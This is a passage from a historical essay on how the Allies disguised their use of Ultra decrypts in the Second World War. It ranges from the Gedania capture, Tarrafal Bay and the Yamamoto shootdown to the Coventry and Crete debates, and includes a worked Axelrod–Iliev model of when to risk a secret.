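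The British took *Gedania* before her crew could sink her. *Bismarck Secret Surfaces After 48 Years*, a 1989 article in the American newspaper Deseret News, describes the British boarding a supply ship called "Gdynia" and capturing a German code. The ship was almost certainly *Gedania*. The article has her leaving from Kiel, but according to the interrogation report, all seven ships operated from the west coast of France. The interrogation report is the safer source, since its compilers had spoken to the crew.

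The capture of *Gedania* could have served as cover. If the Germans had known that the British had her papers, they could have blamed those papers for the losses from 5 June onwards. But the Admiralty wanted to keep captured cipher material secret, and it announced in its communiqué that four vessels had been sunk. If *Gedania* was one of the four, the Admiralty was hiding its best innocent explanation for the losses. Her papers could not have explained the loss of *Belchen*, which the British had sunk the day before they captured *Gedania*.

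The Germans had witnesses to the first loss, that of the tanker *Belchen*. The usual account is that a U-boat rescued her crew, which would explain why the interrogation report does not list her. The survivors could report that British cruisers had come straight to a tanker in a deserted part of the Atlantic. The German navy investigated the losses but went on using Enigma.

### Tarrafal Bay, September 1941

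Three months later, the British tried to attack a meeting of U-boats at Tarrafal Bay, on Santo Antão in the Cape Verde Islands, which belonged to neutral Portugal. According to the usual accounts, U-111 was heading home and was to give its spare torpedoes to U-68. A third boat, U-67, was coming to transfer a sick crewman to U-111.

U-boat headquarters arranged the meeting by radio, and Bletchley read the messages. The Naval Submarine League writes that the British were taking 41 hours to decode a U-boat message in September. That was fast enough because the boats needed days to reach the bay. The Admiralty sent the submarine HMS *Clyde*.

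*Clyde* entered the bay on the night of 27–28 September and found U-68 and U-111 there. She fired torpedoes at U-68 and missed, and U-111 dived. U-67 then arrived and collided with *Clyde* in the dark. All three German boats escaped, although U-67 had to go home with a damaged bow.

There seems to have been no cover story. Sending an aircraft first, as the British did with convoys, would have ruined the attack. A convoy that had been spotted usually still had to reach Africa, but U-boats that saw an aircraft over the bay could submerge and meet somewhere else. The British may have thought they could do without a sighting if the attack succeeded. A submarine arrives unseen, and if *Clyde* had sunk all three boats, German headquarters would have known only that they had stopped answering. Headquarters might have blamed mines, accidents or separate attacks at sea.

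The cover was thin because three U-boat captains survived to report that a British submarine had entered an obscure bay on the very night they were meeting there. A broken cipher explained that timing better than the other possibilities did. The submarine could have been watching the bay because U-boats were known to use neutral anchorages, and the Portuguese or a local informant might have reported them.

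Within a week, a British trawler sank U-111 near the Canary Islands. The British questioned the survivors, and the Admiralty's *"U 111" Interrogation of Survivors* (1941) appeared in November. From then on, a British officer could attribute what he knew of the boat's voyage to prisoners. This helped with cover inside the Admiralty but not with the Germans, because *Clyde* had reached the bay before anyone from U-111 was captured.

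Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had already worried about his ciphers that April. The German navy reassessed them in October and kept using Enigma. The Naval Submarine League considers that assessment among the most critical of the war.

In a popular version of the story, three U-boats meet at a tiny Caribbean island, a British destroyer promptly appears, the boats escape, and Dönitz orders a review of Enigma. Everything except the sea and the type of warship matches Tarrafal Bay. U-boats did not begin operating in the Caribbean until February 1942, just as Bletchley became unable to read their Atlantic messages for ten months, so a decrypt could hardly have led a destroyer to a meeting there during that time. There may have been some later incident, but someone retelling the story more likely confused the two places.

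### The convoy from Naples

The best-known story of missing cover concerns five ships that left Naples for North Africa at a critical point in the fighting. The British learned of them from Ultra but had no time to arrange a sighting. Churchill approved the attack, and the British sank all five. The Germans suspected a leak, so the British sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary agent in Naples on his information. In some versions, the Germans deciphered the message and believed it.

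The story appears to go back to Winterbotham's 1974 memoir. Little had been published about Ultra before then, so an earlier printed source is unlikely. Winterbotham was well placed to know of such a message, but his memoir is much less reliable on particular decrypts and their results. Later writers also disagree about details, and some say that fog, rather than lack of time, prevented the sighting.

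A convoy of five ships lost with all its cargo should be easy to find. Stille, who drew on the British official history, describes several attacks that resemble the story in part:

| Attack | What fits the story | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 1941 | Five ships in one convoy | They were bound for Tripoli, three were sunk, and the attack belongs to a pattern in which search aircraft went first |
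| 8–9 November 1941, the Duisburg convoy | It came from Naples and lost every merchant ship | There were seven, and an aircraft had sighted them |
| 23 November 1941 | Force K destroyed the whole convoy | There were only two ships |
| Late August 1942 | The British sank five ships with fuel just before Rommel's offensive | Stille does not describe them as one convoy |

None of these incidents matches the story well. The August sinkings come closest to its mood, with five ships, vital cargo and a battle about to begin. Someone remembering that fortnight decades later could have merged several sinkings into one. The details about Naples and the total loss might have come from the Duisburg convoy. This is a guess, and a smaller incident could still be behind the story.

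Hinsley's broad claim that every ship was sighted before an attack also counts against the story, although he may not have been thinking of rare exceptions.

Churchill's part in the story makes it easier to test. Commanders in the Mediterranean did not normally need his permission to attack a convoy, so a request to break the rule should have produced a telegram to London and a reply. Churchill's office kept many of the decrypts he read, often with his comments. The message to Naples should also have left records, including an order to send it in a cipher the Germans could read. If Bletchley had learned that the Germans believed the message, there should be a decrypt as well.

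The plan would have had some merit as deception, because a spy in Naples could have explained an attack close to the port, though not one further out that depended on knowing the convoy's course. The message would also have been suspicious, because a real intelligence service has little reason to thank an agent by radio, in a weak cipher, just after using his information.

The story cannot be confirmed, so it should not be counted as a known case of the British attacking without cover. The official history, as Stille used it, mentions no convoy that fits, and the popular retellings give neither a date nor the names of the ships.

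### Admiral Yamamoto, April 1943

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 14 April 1943, American codebreakers read a message in the Japanese navy's main code about his upcoming tour of bases in the Solomon Islands. It gave the date and the times he would leave Rabaul and reach Ballale, a small island near Bougainville. He was to travel in a bomber escorted by six fighters.

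Ballale was just within reach of American P-38 fighters on Guadalcanal. On 18 April sixteen of them flew more than 400 miles, keeping low over the sea and out of sight of the islands. They reached the coast of Bougainville at almost the same minute as Yamamoto's aircraft and shot it down, killing him.

A search aircraft could not have provided cover. Yamamoto was to be in the air for only about two hours, and an aircraft that found him would have warned his escort while the P-38s were too far away to intercept him. The US Navy's rules did not require a search aircraft, but they discouraged giving exact times and places to lower commands. The pilots could not have found a single bomber over the Solomons without an exact time and place.

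The Americans reportedly chose the coastwatchers as their cover. These were Allied observers, many of them Australian, who hid behind Japanese lines and reported ships and aircraft by radio. They had warned of many Japanese air raids, so a report from one of them was believable. In the usual version of the story, a coastwatcher near Rabaul had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft.

The P-38s that met Yamamoto must have left Guadalcanal before he left Rabaul, so no report of his take-off could have sent them. He had been flying for little more than an hour and a half when they met him, but at about 200 miles an hour they needed more than two hours to cover 400 miles. The Japanese could work this out without an American document, because they knew when he had left, where he had been attacked, and roughly how far and how fast a P-38 could fly.

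A coastwatcher could still have been the source if he had heard about the visit beforehand, perhaps from islanders working at a Japanese base. Yamamoto was known for keeping to his timetable, so knowing it might have been enough. But it is much harder to believe that a coastwatcher knew an admiral's schedule than that he counted aircraft.

The Japanese could also have concluded that American fighters on a long patrol had met the two bombers by chance. According to some accounts, the Americans flew similar missions over the area afterwards to make the first look routine. These flights could have helped only if the Japanese saw them, and they would have been more convincing if they had begun a month before Yamamoto died.

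The Americans did keep quiet in public. An announcement would have shown that they knew who was in the bomber, and no fighter pilot could have seen that. They waited for Japan to report the death, which it did on 21 May.

The Americans had much less control over their own men. The pilots had been told whom they were going to kill, and one reportedly claimed the success over the radio on the way home. Word spread around Guadalcanal and then among servicemen elsewhere in the Pacific, some of whom also heard that a broken code lay behind the attack. The coastwatcher story was meant for these men as well as for the Japanese, but the precision of the attack gave the men a reason to doubt it. One American pilot did not return, and if the Japanese had captured him, he could have told them that the fighters had been sent after a named passenger.

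Writers on Ultra often report that the British were angry about the attack, amid wider friction over what they saw as American carelessness. The reports are plausible, though a protest written at the time would be better evidence than later recollection. Britain had reason to worry, because the Japanese ambassador in Berlin reported on German plans and defences in a diplomatic cipher that the Allies could read. If Yamamoto's death had led Japan to change all its ciphers, the Allies could have lost one of their best sources on Germany.

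The attack seems unconnected to the agreement that Washington and Bletchley made a month later. The British rules on cover attached to the agreement were probably written before Yamamoto was killed, and the agreement did not deal with the Japanese navy.

The Americans continued to read Japanese naval messages after Yamamoto's death, and from July 1943 decrypts of a Japanese army shipping code also helped them find merchant ships. Japan therefore did not respond to his death by making all its codes secure. The coastwatcher story may not have been the reason, since the Japanese may never have heard it.

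### Raids that looked routine, 1944 and 1945

In Europe, the Allies sometimes attacked an Ultra target without special cover because they were making so many other raids. According to an American report on the use of Ultra by army commands, reproduced by USCIB, this happened in "some few instances" when air superiority made even a quick reconnaissance flight unnecessary.

In the report's example, an air staff could simply add a village full of German troops to the day's targets. The pilots needed no explanation because American tactical air commands were then attacking inhabited places about a dozen miles behind the German front every day.

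The Germans saw it as one more raid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Allied aircraft hit thirty villages near the front in a day and that six of them contain a large body of troops. Adding one village chosen from a decrypt raises the share with troops from six in thirty to seven in thirty-one, or from 20 to about 23 per cent, which is too small a change for any German officer to notice. Adding five such villages in a day would raise it to 31 per cent, and if the Allies kept this up for weeks, someone comparing the raids might become suspicious. The method therefore worked best when commanders used it rarely, as they did according to the report.

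The strength of the cover also depended on the target. A village near the front was an obvious place to look for troops, and its name alone revealed nothing. An attack on a lone headquarters far to the rear would have been harder to disguise, because there were no similar raids nearby. The method could not have saved the cover at Tarrafal Bay either, since the British did not usually send submarines into Cape Verde anchorages.

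Some commands passed all their Ultra targets to the air force. The American Seventh Army and the XII Tactical Air Command, which supported it, agreed that the airmen would handle every one, and Seventh Army's Ultra officer reported that targets then gave him no trouble. He did not say that the purpose was cover. But an air command already attacking dozens of places could add another without attracting much notice, while a sudden artillery barrage on one crossroads might have made the Germans wonder why it had been chosen.

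The Allies had this freedom only because they had so many aircraft. In 1941 forces on Malta could seldom attack more than one or two convoys at a time, so the Italians could examine each loss separately. By late 1944 the Germans in the west were losing vehicles, bridges and supply dumps to air attack on any clear day. They had little reason to ask why a particular village had been hit, and probably little time to investigate.

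## What did the rule cost?

By late 1944 the Allies had so many aircraft that they could hide a raid on an Ultra target with almost no sacrifice. Earlier, they had fewer ways to hide what they knew. Writers have blamed the protection of Ultra for two disasters, the bombing of Coventry in November 1940 and the loss of Crete in May 1941.

### Coventry, November 1940

On the night of 14 November 1940 the German Air Force bombed Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands, and killed more than 500 people. Winterbotham claimed in 1974 that a decrypt had named the city and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street at 3 p.m. that day. In his version, Churchill took no special measures to protect Coventry because they might have shown the Germans that Britain was reading Enigma. Strange History (2015), a history blog, traces how Anthony Cave Brown presented the story as established fact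 in a 1975 book and David Irving repeated it in 1991.

Most of the relevant decrypts are now public. The timetable below draws mainly on *Bletchley Park and ULTRA*, an unsigned history page, and an article from the International Churchill Society (2009). The entry for the afternoon of the raid follows standard histories of the German bombing campaign.

| Time (November 1940) | What the British learned |
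|---|---|
| 10–11 | A decrypt describes an operation called Moonlight Sonata and lists code words for it, but gives no target or date. |
| 11 or early 12 | A second decrypt gives settings for navigation beams over Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. It has no date, and nothing in it mentions Moonlight Sonata. |
| 13, 01:15, to 15, 02:40 | Bletchley produces no new decrypts. |
| The morning before the raid | The Air Ministry still expects an attack on London. |
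| 14, about 15:00 | Radio monitors find that the German beams cross over Coventry. |

One of the code words in the first decrypt was KORN, which historians now take to mean Coventry, but nobody at Bletchley knew that at the time. Even a fortnight later the word would have been confusing, because an aircraft used it twice in reports during a raid on Southampton.

R. V. Jones, the scientist who led the British work against the beams, received copies of the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham. He said no such message had arrived on the afternoon of the 14th, and he remembered travelling home that evening wondering where the bombers were going. Bletchley had produced nothing new for more than a day and a half before Winterbotham's supposed telephone call, which supports Jones's account. Winterbotham may have confused a decrypt with the radio monitors' discovery, which came at about the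 same hour.

The second decrypt mentioned Coventry, but only as one of three cities and without a date. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the Bletchley section that handled German Air Force decrypts, went further than Jones and overstated the case by saying that Ultra never mentioned Coventry. He was probably right that Churchill expected the raid on London. Churchill returned to the capital that afternoon.

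Whatever Churchill knew, the story also fails because the British could defend Coventry without endangering Ultra once the monitors had found the beams. As the local history site Historic Coventry points out, an aircraft could detect a beam by flying through it, so the Germans could have explained the jamming without suspecting a broken cipher. The British did try to jam the beams, but the German receivers accepted only a narrow band of signals and the jamming had no effect. They also sent up fighters when they learned the target, a response that another International Churchill Society article (2013) calls too little and too late.

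Evacuating Coventry would have been harder to explain, but nobody could have done it in the few hours between the discovery of the beams and the first bombs. Intelligence and air defence failed at Coventry, and the rule on cover did not contribute to that failure.

### Crete, May 1941

The case of Crete is harder to dismiss. The Germans invaded the island from the air on 20 May 1941, and the British had known the outline of the plan for two weeks. On 6 May, London sent Cairo a summary of a decrypt that listed the sequence of the attack. Parachutists would first seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, then aircraft would land other troops, and more troops and supplies would follow by sea. The Allies had about 42,000 troops on the island, and about 22,000 Germans eventually landed. The Germans won because they captured Maleme on the second day and flew in reinforcements.

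Major-General Bernard Freyberg, a New Zealander, commanded the defence. His son Paul argued that the rule on Ultra had stopped him from moving more troops to Maleme. The fullest short statement of the claim is The Spectator's *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to the magazine in which Paul Freyberg gave this sequence:

- On 30 April, General Wavell told Freyberg about Ultra in the garden of a villa near Canea and ordered him not to act on information that came from Ultra alone.
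- On 11 May, Brigadier Dorman-Smith flew in from Cairo with the latest decrypts, a letter from Wavell dated 8 May, and confirmation of the order.
- On 12 May, Freyberg sent Dorman-Smith back with a warning that Crete could not be held unless the rule changed, because most of the troops were along the beaches and not near the airfields.
- On 13 May, Wavell replied that the authorities in England would sooner lose Crete than risk Ultra.

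Paul Freyberg wrote that he had the letter of 8 May. By his description, it showed that Wavell had told his father about Ultra and had forbidden him to mention the source to anyone else on the island. This secrecy rule would not have prevented his father from moving a battalion. Paul Freyberg did not say that he had the letter of 13 May, which matters most. He relied for much of the story on what his father told him shortly before dying in 1963.

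Hinsley gave him some support, writing to him that the rules had probably been stricter around the time of the battle than later in the war. The decrypts of that spring also went to very few people, and a nervous staff in London could well have sent a severe instruction. Wavell therefore quite possibly gave some order of this kind.

The order is much less likely to explain the weak defence of Maleme, because Freyberg had already used Ultra to strengthen the airfields. Stubbs writes in *Indefensible?*, an article in the RAF's journal, that Freyberg's operation instruction of 3 May drew heavily on Ultra. It told Brigadier Puttick, who commanded the Maleme sector, to rearrange his troops so that they could defend the airfield better and support each other in counter-attacks. Puttick made no significant changes in the next 17 days. When the Germans came, 989 men were defending the airfield itself,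 including only 620 of the sector's 7,702 New Zealand troops. Stubbs had a motive for blaming the army, since he was defending the RAF against the charge that it had lost Crete. But the instruction came after the supposed order of 30 April and is hard to reconcile with it.

Freyberg's headquarters had also found a cover story. On 12 May, the day after Dorman-Smith arrived, it issued an appreciation of the likely German plan. *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a paper sceptical of Ultra's value in the battle, prints it in full. The staff attributed the appreciation to earlier German air attacks and to intelligence reports on German resources in the Balkans. It predicted parachute landings around the three airfields, said the whole plan depended on capturing them, and called landings from the sea a secondary danger. Since Freyberg could tell his subordinates all this, he could surely have moved a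 few hundred men without mentioning Ultra.

The Germans might have seen such a move from the air, which is the best reason for treating it differently from a paper that readers had to burn. But they could easily have explained it without suspecting a broken cipher. They had used parachutists to seize airfields in the Netherlands a year earlier, and any competent defender of Crete would have expected them to try again. In *General Freyberg to the Prime Minister of New Zealand*, Freyberg (1941) reported on 1 May that planners had until then expected an attack by aircraft and airborne troops only. Decrypts may also have contributed to that expectation, but the Germans could not have known that.

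In his signals before the battle, Freyberg did not sound as if he thought his orders had made defeat certain. He told Churchill early in May that he was "not in the least anxious about airborne attack", and on 16 May, three days after Wavell's supposed refusal, he told Wavell that his troops would give an excellent account of themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he could not have complained about Ultra in an ordinary signal and generals try to sound confident.

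Most historians of the battle attribute the defeat to other causes. In NZHistory's *The Controversies*, Ian McGibbon, a New Zealand government historian, describes how Lieutenant-Colonel Andrew pulled his battalion off the hill overlooking Maleme on the first night, wrongly believing that the Germans had overrun two of his companies. The neighbouring battalions failed to counter-attack as their orders required, and their brigadier stayed at his headquarters and did not press them. McGibbon also blames Freyberg for leaving the ground west of the Tavronitis river, beside the airfield, unguarded. Paul Freyberg could reply, perhaps rightly, that another battalion there might have made Andrew's mistake harmless, but the British could have sent one and given an ordinary military reason for the move.

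Other critics think Freyberg had too much faith in Ultra, or read it badly. Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald argue that he misread a signal on 21 May, expected an invasion by sea, and delayed the counter-attack on Maleme. McGibbon finds this too simple, because two battalions might have failed even if they had attacked on time.

### Delays and lost chances

There is better evidence for the rule's smaller harms than for the disasters, but they are still hard to measure. If a commander let a convoy reach Tripoli because no aircraft had sighted it, he wrote no strike order or battle report. To prove that the rule was the reason, a historian would have to find the decrypt, show that a force was ready to attack, and rule out bad weather, lack of fuel and a better target elsewhere. The harm is just as hard to measure where officers threw away disguised decrypts because they took them for unreliable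 reports from agents.

The clearest delay was in attacking U-boats that met supply submarines in mid-ocean to refuel. Bletchley could read the orders for these meetings, and standard histories of the Atlantic campaign describe a dispute about them in the spring of 1943. The US Navy wanted to attack, while the Admiralty urged restraint because a series of attacks at such remote places would be hard to explain. Hinsley dates the offensive against the refuelling points to June to August and thinks it helped cripple the U-boat command. If so, each month of delay helped the U-boats. But the Allies also needed escort carriers to reach these places, and few were available before that spring, so caution was only one reason for the delay.

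Some delays came from the wider secrecy around Ultra, not from the rule on cover. The authorities normally insisted on decrypting Enigma in England and sending the results abroad. In July 1942 they made what Hinsley calls a rare exception and let a team in Cairo decrypt messages in the key that linked the German army and air force in Africa, because commanders there needed the intelligence faster.

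During the fighting on Crete, Bletchley also withheld some decrypts from General Freyberg, who most needed them. *The Battle of Crete 1941* prints two signals of 21 May marked "General Freyberg not informed". One reported that the Germans believed Maleme airfield was usable and that a parachute battalion had landed nearby. This might have been Freyberg's first clear news of the position there. The signals include no reason for withholding them. Officers in London may have feared that the Germans would overrun his headquarters and capture the papers, or they may simply have chosen poorly. Hinsley's official history calls the selection of intelligence for Cairo at that time "patchy and capricious".

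In each of these cases the Allies gave up an immediate advantage to preserve Ultra for later. Whether that was sensible depends on how much each use of Ultra risked exposing it.

### A model of when to risk a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a way to think about this choice. He considered any resource that could surprise an enemy but might be lost once used, such as a double agent, a new weapon or a broken code. In a footnote he asked whether Coventry had been such a case, and cited both Cave Brown's claim and the historians who rejected it.

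He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which a player can cash in on a roll or pay to wait for a better one. On average, cashing in on any roll was worth $7, waiting for a three or more was worth $8.25, the best result, and waiting for a six lost $3. A player could therefore do worse by waiting too long as well as by cashing in too soon.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret weaknesses in an enemy's computers. Such a weakness resembles a broken cipher, since the enemy can remove it once he knows about it and may remove it by accident even if nobody uses it. They assume that the owner knows what is at stake now but not what will be at stake later, and that he uses the secret whenever the stakes reach a fixed threshold. The value of the secret is then:

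V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the expected value of the secret to its owner, counting present and future uses.
- s is the stakes in the current period, meaning what the owner would gain by using the secret now.
- T is the threshold, the lowest stakes at which he uses it.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes in a given period reach the threshold.
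- G(T) is the average gain from a use, so it is the average of all stakes at or above T.
- w is the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain one period from now is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today.
- S, which they call stealth, is the probability that the secret survives a period in which he uses it.
- P, or persistence, is the probability that it survives a period in which he does not.

The first half of the formula covers periods when the owner uses the secret. He takes the gain and keeps the future value if the secret survives. The second half covers periods when he waits and gets only the future value. V appears on both sides because the owner who still has the secret next period faces the same problem again. Collecting the terms gives:

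V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and an unused secret always survives, so P is 1. If use destroys the secret half the time, S is 0.5. An owner with a threshold of 4 acts in half of all periods and gains an average of 5 each time. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, and the bottom is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 0.325. The secret is therefore worth about 7.7.

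Axelrod and Iliev calculated the values for 50 per cent survival in the table below. The values for 90 per cent come from the same formula.

| Threshold | Share of periods with a use | Average gain per use | Value if 50% of uses are survived | Value if 90% of uses are survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 7.0 | **19.0** |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 7.5 | 18.8 |
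| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | **7.7** | 17.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

When survival rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the best threshold falls from 4 to 2 and the secret becomes about two and a half times as valuable. Good cover for Ultra had this effect. A search aircraft over a convoy made Ultra more likely to survive the attack, so commanders could attack less important convoys. If cover were perfect and S were 1, the owner should use the secret every time, and it would be worth 35.

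### The price of an attack without cover

In the same model, an owner who acts now gets s + wSV and one who waits gets wPV, so he should act when s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value he expects to lose by acting. In the example with 50 per cent survival, that loss is 0.45 × 7.7, or about 3.5, so he should act on a 4 but not on a 3.

This helps to estimate how much the demand for reconnaissance reduced Ultra's value. Suppose, with invented figures, that commanders can arrange cover for only two targets in every three and leave the rest alone, and that Ultra survives 90 per cent of covered attacks. The best threshold is still 2, but Ultra is worth 14.8 instead of 19, a loss of about a fifth. The commanders still do almost twice as well as those who attack without cover, when Ultra survives only half the time. On these figures, the rule would have been worth having even if it had stopped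 well over half of all attacks.

When cover is available two times in three, an absolute ban on attacks without cover loses nothing compared with a rule that allows an exception for important targets. An attack without cover loses 0.45 × 14.8, or about 6.7, while the highest stakes are 6, so the exception would never be worth using.

The answer changes if a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest, for example, stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If everything else stays the same, the loss from an attack without cover is about 23. With no aircraft to explain the attack, a commander should then pass up a stake of 16 but act on one of 32. The best policy in war may look like this, since one battle can matter more than fifty convoys.

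The Allies' written rule required cover and warned against risking Ultra for "momentary tactical advantage". The cover requirement raised S, and the warning set a threshold without giving a number. The model supports both, but not the claim that a small advantage could never justify any risk. With 90 per cent survival, an owner who refused everything worth less than 5 would give up about a quarter of the secret's value. In practice the Allies attacked many ordinary convoys once an aircraft had sighted them, so they acted more like the model than the rule's wording suggests.

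The model also bears on the American argument of 1946. The Navy members wanted commanders to weigh the gain against the danger, as the formula does, and the case of the 32 supports them. But V in the formula is Ultra's value to every front. If a commander counted only his own theatre, and it received a tenth of the benefit, he would put the loss risked by an attack without cover at about 0.7 instead of 6.7 and would attack every time. The Army members therefore had good reason to fear leaving the calculation to individual commanders.

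Nobody could have supplied these numbers during the war. A computer security researcher complained on a University of Kent blog that users of the model have to guess some probabilities and "measure some unmeasurables". The complaint is fair, and the comparisons above are more useful than the figures. S is a particular problem for Ultra because it would probably have fallen as the run of lucky sightings grew longer.

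P was also less than 1. Bletchley lost the German army's Enigma in Africa in early December 1941 and did not recover any of it until the following April, for reasons unrelated to careless attacks. In the model, protecting a secret is worth less if it may be lost anyway. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, for instance, the best threshold falls from 4 to 3. The drafters of the written rule made no allowance for this, and a commander in the field rarely knew how secure a particular source was.

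In May 1941, London had good reason to keep its reading of Enigma secret. Bletchley was about to read the German navy's traffic regularly, and Hinsley cites an estimate that the decrypts saved about 350 merchant ships in the second half of that year. Losing Crete to protect that source could have been justified if saving the island had really meant exposing Ultra. But putting another battalion beside an obvious target would have added very little to the risk of exposure. The rule was made for attacks that only Ultra could explain. If Wavell did forbid the extra battalion, he was applying the rule to a precaution that needed no special explanation.

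## Did the Axis believe the cover?

The German and Italian navies repeatedly tried to explain their losses, and mostly settled on answers that were wrong or only partly right. It is harder to tell how much the Allied cover stories contributed to this, because the Germans trusted their ciphers anyway. A calculation helps separate the effects of cover and trust.

### How suspicion should have grown

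Suppose an Axis investigator puts the odds that the enemy is reading his cipher at 1 to 99. Each attack multiplies those odds, as in the earlier example of the convoys. Let the multiplier be 3 for an attack with no visible explanation and 1.2 for an attack that follows a sighting. After n attacks of the same kind:

New odds = starting odds × (3 or 1.2)ⁿ

All the figures are invented for illustration.

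| Starting odds that the cipher is broken | Attacks | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 5 without cover | 243 | 71% |
| 1 to 99 | 5 with cover | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 to 99 | 25 with cover | 95 | 49% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 25 with cover | 95 | 1% |

After five attacks without cover, the first investigator thinks his cipher is probably broken. Each covered attack raises his suspicion only a little, and after 25 of them he is almost evenly divided about whether it is broken. A colleague who starts with much more trust in the cipher is still nearly certain it is safe after the same 25 attacks.

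The calculation assumes that once the investigator has supposed the cipher sound or broken, he learns nothing from one attack about the chance of the next. That is doubtful, because a single cause could explain a run of sightings. Suppose the first investigator also sees a one in ten chance that the enemy has a huge search force, which would make covered attacks just as likely as a broken cipher would. He then considers the huge force ten times as likely as a broken cipher, and no number of covered attacks will change that ratio. Unless he finds a way to count the aircraft, the probability that the cipher is broken can't rise above about 9 per cent.

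### Submarines and aircraft that did not exist

The Axis had heavy shipping losses to explain in the Mediterranean. Hinsley said in his London lecture that losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of all ships sailed before and during the British offensive of November 1941. In October 1942 the British sank 45 per cent of the cargo.

Hinsley said in Cambridge that the Germans and Italians believed the cover. Because an aircraft or submarine had apparently found every convoy, they assumed that the British had 400 submarines, when the actual number was 25. They also imagined a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, which by his account had three aircraft.

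A staff could make this kind of mistake by assuming that submarines found convoys only by patrolling and waiting. It would then have to suppose there were far more of them to explain the sightings. An estimate of 400 implies that the British were finding ships sixteen times as often as 25 submarines could have by luck.

The figure of 400 British submarines is hard to accept. Germany's whole U-boat fleet in 1943 was about that size, and the Italians, who had noticed Force K's arrival at Malta within a day, could hardly have believed in so many submarines without asking where they were based. Hinsley gave the figure in answer to a question and named no Axis document. It may have been one officer's guess, or a story exaggerated in retelling at Bletchley. The general claim that the Axis overestimated British search forces is more believable, since a large search force was the simplest explanation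 for so many sightings.

If the Axis did believe in a large force on Malta, this may have made it keener to bomb the island, though the Germans had good reason to do so anyway because real ships and aircraft were attacking from it. In his London lecture, Hinsley said that the shipping losses caused Germany to strengthen its air power in the Mediterranean and to send 21 U-boats there, a third of its operational fleet. The bombing neutralised Malta and for a time cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. An enemy who blamed the wrong cause for its losses could therefore still stop the British from using the decrypts.

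### Treason in Italy

Many histories of the desert war describe German officers blaming Italian spies or traitors for the loss of Rommel's supplies. Treason at headquarters fitted the evidence better than a spy in the docks, who could not have known about a change of course at sea. To an investigator who had ruled out a broken cipher, more precise British attacks implied a more senior traitor. If the unconfirmed story of a British message thanking an agent in Naples is true, the message would have encouraged this suspicion.

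The Axis could have tested whether the cipher, rather than people, was leaking information. For example, headquarters could have sent a false sailing order by radio, told almost nobody, and watched for British bombers. The British procedure gave some protection against this trap, because a search aircraft would have gone first and found nothing, and the bombers would probably have stayed on the ground. The Italians would have seen at most an aircraft on what looked like an ordinary patrol. An investigator could have repeated the test and counted the patrols, but he would have needed many trials, because the British could not attack every real convoy either.

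The Italians sometimes suspected the ciphers, and they warned the Germans about theirs. Hinsley says the Italians rather looked down on cipher machines and relied mainly on codebooks. They had some reason to, because Bletchley could not read the new codebooks that the Italian forces introduced in 1940. But the Italians also used a cipher machine, the C-38m, and it was one of the machines whose decrypted messages led to the loss of their convoys.

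The Italians were also warning an ally that did not treat them as equals. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a study by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, reports that after Italy surrendered in September 1943, Italian naval intelligence officers told the Allies they had exchanged technical information and captured cipher documents with Berlin, but as subordinates. They had never learned much about how the German organisation worked. The two services visited each other but kept no permanent liaison. A German officer who already suspected the Italians of leaking could easily dismiss an Italian suggestion that the leak was on the German side.

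The suspicion of treason continued after the war. In 1952 the Italian writer Antonino Trizzino published *Navi e poltrone* ("Ships and Armchairs"), in which he accused senior naval officers of betraying the fleet, and some of them took him to court. Two facts seemed to support such accusations. The United States had decorated Admiral Franco Maugeri, the wartime head of Italian naval intelligence, and the 1947 peace treaty barred Italy from prosecuting its citizens merely for having helped the Allies during the war.

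Both facts had innocent explanations. Maugeri had worked with the Allies after Italy changed sides, and the treaty clause protected anyone who had done the same. But nobody could offer the public a better explanation for the lost convoys until the Ultra secret came out in 1974. In *Il vero traditore* ("The Real Traitor"), published in 1981, the historian Alberto Santoni argued that Ultra had been responsible.

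The existence of Ultra removes the main reason for thinking that an Italian officer betrayed anything, though it does not prove that none did. The British could have learned the sailing times and courses from decrypts instead. The British authorities knew this all along but kept silent for nearly thirty years, while Italian officers defended themselves against an accusation they could have answered with the decrypts.

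### Radar and the missing convoys

In the Atlantic the Germans had to explain why their U-boats were finding so little. Between March and June 1941 the U-boats had sunk an average of 282,000 tons of Allied shipping a month. The average fell to 120,000 tons in the second half of the year, and the November total was 62,000, although more U-boats were at sea for most of those six months.

Two years later, the German navy's own intelligence made the puzzle harder to explain. *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic* counts 38 convoys on the main eastbound routes between September 1943 and February 1944. U-boat headquarters mentioned 34 of them in its messages to U-boats. It knew the convoys' timetable well, but its patrol lines kept missing them.

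Hinsley said that the British disguised their use of Ultra by spreading a story about radar. They told pilots to say, if captured and questioned, that British radar could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also let captured U-boat men write home, presumably because a prisoner who believed that a device had found his boat would say so in good faith.

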